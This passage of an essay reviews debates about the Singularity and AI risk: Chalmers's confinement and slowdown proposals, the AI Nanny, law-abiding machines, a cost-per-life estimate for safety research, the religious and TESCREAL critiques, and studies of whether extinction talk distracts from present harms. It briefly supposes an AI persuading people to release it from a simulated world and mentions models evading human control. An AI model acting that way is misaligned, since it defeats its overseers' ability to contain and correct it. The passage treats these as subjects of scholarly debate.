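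Leaving a value out could be as harmful as including a bad one. Chalmers argued that if a very powerful AI valued scientific progress but was indifferent to people, we could not expect to survive in the long run. Programmers who write an AI by hand can set its goals directly, but if they train it, they can only reward the behaviour they want, which gives them less control over the values behind it. Today's developers train their language models, so they have this problem.

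Chalmers also wanted to slow any explosion down. He proposed giving the first AIs a strong dislike of creating successors, so that people could study each generation before deciding whether to build the next. He also suggested keeping early systems in a simulated world with as little information about humans as possible, because an AI that knew about people could persuade them to let it out, perhaps by promising to cure diseases. He thought this would almost certainly fail to confine a superintelligence but might work for a while with weaker systems. If one of them turned out badly, he would slow it down instead of switching it off, because killing conscious minds would be "a form of genocide".

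AI companies have done nearly the opposite. They train their models on an enormous amount of human writing and then connect them to the internet, because this makes them useful. Chalmers had warned that competition might lead developers to ignore his constraints.

Two commentators on the paper preferred other safeguards. One of them, Goertzel, proposed an "AI Nanny", a machine slightly more intelligent than people that would stop anyone from building a stronger one until the risks were better known. Chalmers replied that a nanny would be harder to build than an ordinary AI of the same level, so a more capable rival would probably exist by the time the nanny was ready.

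Hanson thought it more important for machines to obey the law than to share our values. People already live this way, disagreeing about much but still keeping contracts. Chalmers objected that a much stronger machine might gain little from keeping its agreements with us. His objection is convincing for a single superintelligence, but Hanson's idea looks better if progress is slow and many machines of similar ability have reason to enforce the law against each other.

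### Is a 1 per cent chance enough?

Some of the commentators thought other subjects deserved more attention. McDermott was more worried about environmental catastrophe followed by nuclear war, and Dennett about our dependence on the internet. Chalmers answered that one subject can be worth studying even if another is more important. If there is even a 1 per cent chance of a singularity in the next century, he wrote, at least a hundred people should be thinking hard about it now, which would leave thousands to think about the internet and millions to think about the environment.

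The cost would be small. A hundred researchers at $200,000 a year each would cost $2 billion over a century. Suppose a singularity that went badly would kill all eight billion people, and that the research makes this outcome one-tenth of a percentage point less likely if a singularity happens. The expected number of lives saved is

8,000,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 80,000

or one for every $25,000. Rich countries often spend much more than that to save a life.

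This calculation differs from the arguments that Karnofsky compared to Pascal's Mugging. One per cent is the size of risk that people ordinarily insure against, and the calculation does not count trillions of people who may live in the future. However, the result also depends on how much the research helps, and my figure for that, one-tenth of a percentage point, is a guess. If the true figure were a million times smaller, saving each life would cost $25 billion.

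Chalmers admitted that the thinking might not improve the outcome, but he said nobody could judge this without first doing a good deal of it. This is a good reason to start the work but a weaker one to continue it for decades, because by then donors can ask what it has achieved. His argument also supports only a modest effort, and far more than a hundred people now work on AI safety. Anyone who wants thousands of researchers must either argue for a probability above 1 per cent or give evidence that the extra people would help.

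### Does the Singularity repeat a religious story?

Geraci (2008), in *Apocalyptic AI*, identifies three features of early Jewish and Christian beliefs about the end of the world. Believers felt alienated from the world, hoped for a new heavenly one, and expected to receive purified bodies to live in it. Geraci finds the same pattern in popular books by Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec. Both men complain that the body has a poor memory and a short life, expect a paradise inside computers, and plan to enter it by uploading their minds. In their account, technological evolution makes this inevitable, as God's plan did for the earlier believers.

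In *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot (2026) extends the comparison to newer technology enthusiasts. Critics quoted in *Big bang, low bar* similarly say that the claims of people who fear AI "sound closer to a religion than research".

The resemblance does not make the predictions false. Geraci considers them important "whether or not they are plausible", because they influence what the public and governments will pay for. He also argues that a society's religion affects how people receive robots, and notes that Shinto priests often performed rituals when Japanese factories first installed them. Someone could accept this claim about culture and still think that Kurzweil's forecasts were right.

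Geraci's comparison also fits some authors much better than others. Chalmers points out that few religious forerunners of the Singularity include anything like a machine that builds a better machine. The Singularity Institute came to expect disaster unless people solved a difficult technical problem, which is quite unlike a promise of salvation. Vinge was uneasy even about living forever. He thought a mind that never grew would eventually resemble "a repeating tape loop", and one that kept growing might have little fellow feeling for the person it had once been.

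The criticism is most useful as a warning about wishful thinking. Kurzweil was born in 1948 and would be 97 in 2045, so he probably wouldn't live to see the merger if it came much later. This gives him a motive to believe in an early date, but his evidence still has to be judged separately.

### The charge of objectionable roots

In 2023 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the name TESCREAL for a family of ideologies. It stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalist ideology, effective altruism and longtermism, according to *TESCREAL*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR. Gebru and Torres argue that the values behind much of the effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) come from eugenics, the movement that tried to "improve" humanity by controlling who had children. They say that racism and other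 prejudices remain widespread among the people building AGI, and that the systems these people build harm marginalised groups and concentrate power. They also say that these people use talk of "safety" to avoid being held responsible.

Some evidence supports parts of this. Many of the same people belonged to several of these movements, and Bostrom sent his racist email of 1996 to the Extropians' mailing list. But this shared history does not show that everyone in the movements has the same values. Kurzweil wants people to merge with machines, while MIRI wants governments to stop anybody from building superintelligent ones. Companies also expect to make money from general AI, a reason to build it that has nothing to do with eugenics.

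Even if the whole history were correct, we could not learn from it whether a badly designed AI could kill people. Gebru and Torres's practical advice is stronger than their history. They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks, because people can work out how to make such systems safe. An engineer can test whether a program reads X-rays correctly, but nobody can list everything that a general AI might do. Soares, who is much more worried about extinction than they are, makes a similar exception for specialised AI.

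### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* lists wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography among the harms that AI already causes. Critics worry that talk of extinction draws attention away from these harms. Noema warned in 2023 that such talk could distract regulators, researchers and the public.

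*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks this criticism into steps and questions each one. For example, critics say that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which distracts people from present harms. The paper replies that ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the fear, and that more investment would not necessarily make people ignore discrimination. It does concede that technology executives can distract from present harms when they resist regulation and promise to regulate themselves.

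Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim in three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly Americans and some Britons. One group read five headlines and short introductions about AI threatening humanity. Other groups read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, and how likely and how serious those harms were. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the average ratings compared with the control group.

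| Rating | Earlier experiment | Final experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's ability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Seriousness of immediate harm (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the two increases in the first row and the 0.18 in the second are clearly distinguishable from chance after the researchers correct for the number of tests they ran. The drop of 0.42, the only result that supports the critics, narrowly misses that standard and did not reappear in the final and largest experiment. In every group of that experiment, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harm than existential harm.

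This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people stop caring about present harms. It is weaker evidence about the effect of years of such headlines, and no evidence about how legislators spend their time or foundations spend their money. Hoes told the University of Zurich that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems, which is a more careful claim than the title of her article. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the effect on institutions as an open question, and cites researchers who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

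Because institutions have limited money and time, concern about superintelligence is more likely to divert them from present harms than to make people care less about those harms. A parliamentary committee that devotes its only hearing of the year to superintelligence cannot use it to examine wrongful arrests. But some measures would help with both problems. An inspector with access to a company's models could check whether they discriminate against job applicants and whether they try to evade human control.
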